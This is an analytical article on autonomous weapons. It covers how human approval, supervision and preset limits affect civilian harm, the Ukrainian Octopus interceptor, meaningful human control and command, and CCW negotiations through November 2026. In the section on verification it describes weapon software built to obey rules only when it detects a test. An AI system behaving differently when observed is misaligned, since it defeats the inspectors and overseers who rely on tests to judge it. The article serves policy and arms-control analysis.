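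Approving a drone's attacks can look almost the same on a screen as supervising them with the power to veto. But if jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval will not attack, while a supervised one will carry on because the operator's veto can't reach it.

### Limits fixed before launch

Limits are the only one of the four controls that needs neither a live link nor quick reactions. Their effect is also easy to calculate. Suppose drones search 50 square kilometres, each containing four civilian objects that look like the target, and the classifier wrongly selects 1 per cent of these objects. The area contains 200 look-alikes, so the expected number of wrong selections is two. Reducing the area to 5 square kilometres leaves 20 look-alikes and lowers that number to 0.2.

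| Area searched | Look-alike objects | Expected wrong selections at 1% false alarms | Chance of at least one | Expected wrong selections if a fault raises false alarms to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 square kilometres | 200 | 2 | 87% | 100 |
| 5 square kilometres | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 10 |

*Illustrative numbers. The chance of at least one assumes that the errors are independent.*

The last column is the best argument for limits. The smaller area cuts the harm by nine-tenths even though nobody planning the mission knows about the fault. A limit on the number of strikes works in the same way. Drones limited to three strikes in total can make at most three wrong ones, whatever is wrong with the software. With single-use drones, the commander sets this limit by deciding how many to launch.

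Time limits matter because civilians move. If another 40 look-alikes drive through the smaller area every hour, a half-hour search puts 40 at risk in total and doubles the expected number of wrong selections to 0.4. A six-minute search puts 24 at risk, and the expected number is 0.24.

Tight limits on the area a drone may attack cause it to miss targets. A commander who knows only that the enemy is somewhere in the 50 square kilometres, and who picks 5 of them at random, will on average miss nine-tenths of the targets as well. An army with poor intelligence will miss more targets under tight limits than one with good intelligence, so the pressure to loosen the limits will be greatest when the commander knows least. They also fail if the drone can't determine its position.

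### When the link goes quiet

Engineers have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact with its operator will fly home, land, destroy itself or carry on. If it carries on, it may still complete its mission, but nobody can call it off. The other three options protect people from a weapon that nobody can supervise.

Requiring drones to turn back whenever they lose their link also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming. One good jammer can turn back 100 drones and protect everything within its range. Few armies will accept that in a war where jamming is constant. A drone that must save enough battery to fly home can also go only about half as far. It returns over its own side's troops with a live warhead, and may lead the enemy to its crew.

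Much depends on how long the drone waits before it treats the link as lost. If contact often drops for five seconds and the drone aborts after three, it will rarely reach a target. If it waits a minute while flying at 90 kilometres an hour, it travels 1.5 kilometres with nobody able to stop it.

A sensible compromise is to let a drone finish attacking a target that a person approved before contact was lost, but forbid it to choose a new one. Last-stage guidance roughly follows this rule. It doesn't protect civilians who arrive after the approval, but it shortens the time between the human decision and the explosion from an hour to seconds.

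### Octopus and the cost of asking first

Air defence provides the best case against requiring a person to approve every shot. Ukrainian manufacturers designed the Octopus interceptor to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that when an enemy sends enough drones to saturate the defences, waiting for approvals can cause more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance.

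In an invented example, 60 attack drones arrive within five minutes. Interceptors destroy 80 per cent of the drones they engage, and every two that get through kill one person on average. An operator who needs ten seconds for each approval can approve 30 interceptions in that time. The interceptors then destroy 24 drones, 36 get through, and about 18 people die. If the system engages all 60 without waiting for approval, 12 get through and about six people die, 12 fewer than with approval.

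Two more operators would remove the queue in this example, so the numbers support better staffing as well as more autonomy. But extra operators can't help if the decision has to be made within a fraction of a second. The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how often Octopus hits its target or what it has hit by mistake, so the argument is logical but not yet backed by evidence from use.

The logic of air defence doesn't transfer easily to attacks on the ground. Waiting to intercept an explosive may let it kill people, while waiting in most ground attacks lets a target such as a truck get away. However, a commander whose troops are under fire may face the same urgency as an air-defence crew. The target in air defence also has nobody on board who could surrender or be wounded, and far fewer harmless objects resemble it. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so nearly every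 unknown small aircraft heading for a city at night is hostile, and even a mediocre classifier will mostly select real targets. A mistaken interception often wastes only the interceptor.

None of this holds everywhere. The Patriot crews of 2003 were defending against missiles when they shot down friendly aircraft, and Iran Air Flight 655 was in open airspace when it was shot down. Falling wreckage can also hit people. The Cipher Brief would require human approval only for slower decisions with heavy political or ethical weight, and leave fast defensive ones to supervised machines. That division seems right, provided an army doesn't later use the same software to attack vehicles on a road because it worked well against drones.

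### Meaningful human control

A person who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude this kind of routine approval, but it left open what would count as meaningful control.

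The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most developed account of meaningful human control in 2018. It sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

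The conditions classify weapons differently from the usual test of whether a human is in the loop. A drone that can't recognise surrender fails the tracking condition wherever soldiers might surrender, because its users have a strong reason to spare those soldiers and the drone can't respond to that reason. An interceptor over closed airspace could pass even if nobody approves its shots, because almost the only fact that matters is whether the object is an attack drone. A weapon with a human in the loop can still fail. If the operator has 12 seconds per target and doesn't know how often the classifier is wrong, it is hard to name anyone who understands what the weapon will do.

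The attack on the grain trailers in the earlier example fails the tracing condition because no single person knew about both the software fault and the harvest traffic. Having a named officer check each mission against the known faults would help an army meet the condition.

Critics object that a drone can meet the conditions to different degrees. No drone responds to every relevant fact, and neither condition specifies how many it may miss. Two armies could field the same drone and honestly disagree about whether people control it. The United States made a related complaint in Geneva in 2025. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, quotes the US delegation in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* warning against "a subjective approach" that would vary with each state and its policies. Austria replied that control is not far from ideas already in the law of war, and that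 earlier treaties, such as the one on cluster munitions, had also introduced new concepts for new problems.

Kahn doubts the premise, writing that requiring a human to control a machine has never been standard practice when people hand tasks to tools, in war or outside it, and that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. This is a strong objection to rules that only require somebody to be present, but a weaker one to the two conditions, which also treat presence as insufficient.

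For anyone worried about amplification, a more serious weakness is that control can serve a bad purpose. If the planner of the Zaporizhzhia strike wanted to blow up a civilian petrol station, a drone that picked out the propane tanks acted quite closely in line with his reasons. Counting only the relevant *moral* reasons would exclude his, but the standard would then measure whether the attack was right, which the law of war already does, instead of measuring control.

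### Meaningful human command

In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a supervisor who micromanages them, and that it holds back the military use of more capable machines. In their view, people should move from controlling machines to commanding them as the machines take on more of the execution.

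The model is mission command, which armies trace to nineteenth-century Prussia and which NATO has adopted as its general approach. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets how much risk they may take, and leaves them to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions: establishing the intent, deciding who does what, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. With a drone force, people would then do most of their work before launch, when they give the orders and set the limits.

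When each drone needs less attention, one person can operate more of them, but supervises each less closely. Relying on limits therefore reflects what already happens more accurately than promising that someone will watch 100 drones. It is better to put the effort into the limits, which still work under jamming, than to depend on a supervisor who may not be able to see the strikes.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because mission command relies on a lieutenant understanding the purpose of an order, while a drone has only its target profile. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this, answering "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. Mission command also depends on mutual trust and on subordinates who can tell a commander that an order is wrong.

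For the drones now in use, "command" therefore means writing orders and setting limits. If the drone has no radio, the commander can't monitor it either. The commander can still assess the strike afterwards and change the next order, but can't direct the drone during the attack as an officer would direct a platoon. The proposal would be safest with strict rules on area, time and number of strikes, and most dangerous if an army took "command" as permission to give a vague order and let the machine interpret it.

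### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols for types such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

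A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 discussing "elements" of a possible set of rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text developed through a series of drafts. It was not public when the Dutch government announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

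The draft of December 18, 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), held that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep these weapons within the law. It went on to list measures that states should take:

- put the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
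- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

The same draft told states to "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" among supervisors. It didn't specify which measures, or how to tell whether they had worked.

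Of the four controls, this draft relies heavily on preset limits. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Because the fourth measure is worded with "and/or", a drone without a radio could comply by carrying a timer that disarms it. Armies facing heavy jamming would probably accept only this wording, but under it a weapon that nobody can call back could count as being under human judgement and control.

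The wording shifted several times before September. A draft of July 2026 kept most of the limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts, urged states to keep them and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate was referring to "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that order, "human" clearly applies to "judgment" but may not apply to "control", and a government could argue that software may do some of the controlling.

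The chairman had also removed a paragraph from the December text instructing states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

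According to the chairman's summary, the adopted report still requires human judgment and control, and specifies how people exercise them. He mentioned measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life but did not name automation bias, so it isn't clear whether the report kept the December text's line on it. Armenia had welcomed safeguards on "bias" in the draft of September 3, but it may not have meant automation bias, because the December text also used the word for skewed training data.

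The chairman recorded that the definition covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its makers designed it for. Under this definition, as under the Pentagon's directive, a person has chosen the target if they have located a particular formation, but not if they have only specified a category. By that test, a drone given a list of propane tanks and a search area is autonomous, while a drone steered onto one marked tank isn't.

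Türkiye joined the consensus, but its conditions show how little the text may bind anyone. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text should not become the basis for a treaty.

### The mandate of November 21

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Review conferences take place only every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

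The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. After talks through the night, the states agreed early on November 21 only to spend two years working on an instrument. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The expert group can recommend whether the result should be legally binding, but no state has committed itself to a treaty. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

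At the rough rate given earlier for the Zaporizhzhia sector, Russia would send about 26,000 more autonomous Molniyas in the two years before the mandate ends.

The United States opposed both binding rules and a mandate to negotiate them. This fits its complaint in 2025 and its own directive, which calls for human judgment over the use of force. A treaty requiring human control might be stricter than that directive.

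Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. In November, the Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks.

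Russia is right that existing law forbids an attack on a civilian petrol station, with or without a human in the loop. The rules discussed in Geneva would add little in a case where the planner meant to hit one. They would matter more when nobody intended the harm, because limits on area, time and number of strikes reduce the damage from a mistake. If each state chooses its own form of control, it also decides how much damage a mistake can do.

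A large majority of states support a treaty, though the counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 states at the conference spoke in favour of talks on a binding ban. In October, by the ICRC's count, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Supporting such a general call commits a government to much less than accepting a particular text.

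LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine also builds interceptors that fire without approval, so it may expect that the rules would still allow them while restricting drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and wants more than the experts' text offers. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of them.

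Its second demand would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects, such as a bus carrying troops, can become civilian again before the drone arrives. The rule would make a large practical difference because it would exclude propane tanks and ordinary lorries, the categories with the most civilian look-alikes, from any target profile. It would also have a real military drawback, because armies at war move much of their ammunition in ordinary lorries.

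Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked states to put the section containing the line on automation bias into a binding treaty. The coalition called the November result a "watered-down mandate". Austria had predicted in September that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle. An optimist could reply that states now have a definition, after years of failing to agree on one.

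### Two identical drones

Even a strong treaty would be hard to verify, a problem that older arms agreements mostly avoided. Inspectors can count missile silos and measure the size of a warship's guns. But if permitted and banned drones differ only in their software, inspectors may have nothing to count or measure, and an army can replace the software in minutes, even after an inspection.

The Geneva definition makes this problem harder because it depends on what a system is capable of doing. A drone with last-stage guidance already has most of the parts it needs to search for targets. It is unclear whether such a drone counts as capable if its makers have written the search function but switched it off, or if an update would add it. A broad reading would cover a large share of modern military drones, while a narrow one would let an army keep thousands of drones that need only an update to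 become autonomous.

Inspectors could read the source code, but Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share code or training data. Other armies are likely to object too, partly because they may want to cheat and partly because an enemy with the code could fool the classifier more easily.

A cryptographic fingerprint would reveal less. It is a short number computed from a piece of software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. A trusted body would still have to examine one version, but inspectors could then compare fingerprints to check that other drones carried it. A fingerprint taken in a warehouse would not show what software a crew loads at the front.

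Inspectors could also fly a drone, cut its link to the operator and see whether it attacks a dummy target. But software can be designed to follow the rules only when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test.

Some limits are easier to check because they are physical. A drone with one small warhead can make only one strike, and its battery limits how far it can fly. A treaty that capped each autonomous weapon's strikes and flying time would give inspectors something to measure, but it would not limit how many such drones an army launches.

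Most other evidence would come after an attack, and investigators can't count on finding an unencrypted computer in the wreckage. A treaty could require armies to keep mission files and records of each strike, and to produce them when somebody alleges a violation. A guilty state might forge these records or refuse to produce them, though a refusal would at least be public.

Agreements can work without inspections if states have little to gain by cheating. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have largely kept to it, but these weapons were never very useful. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. Autonomous drones are cheap, resist jamming and spare an army's own operators, so a government that suspected its enemy of cheating would be under heavy pressure to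 cheat too.
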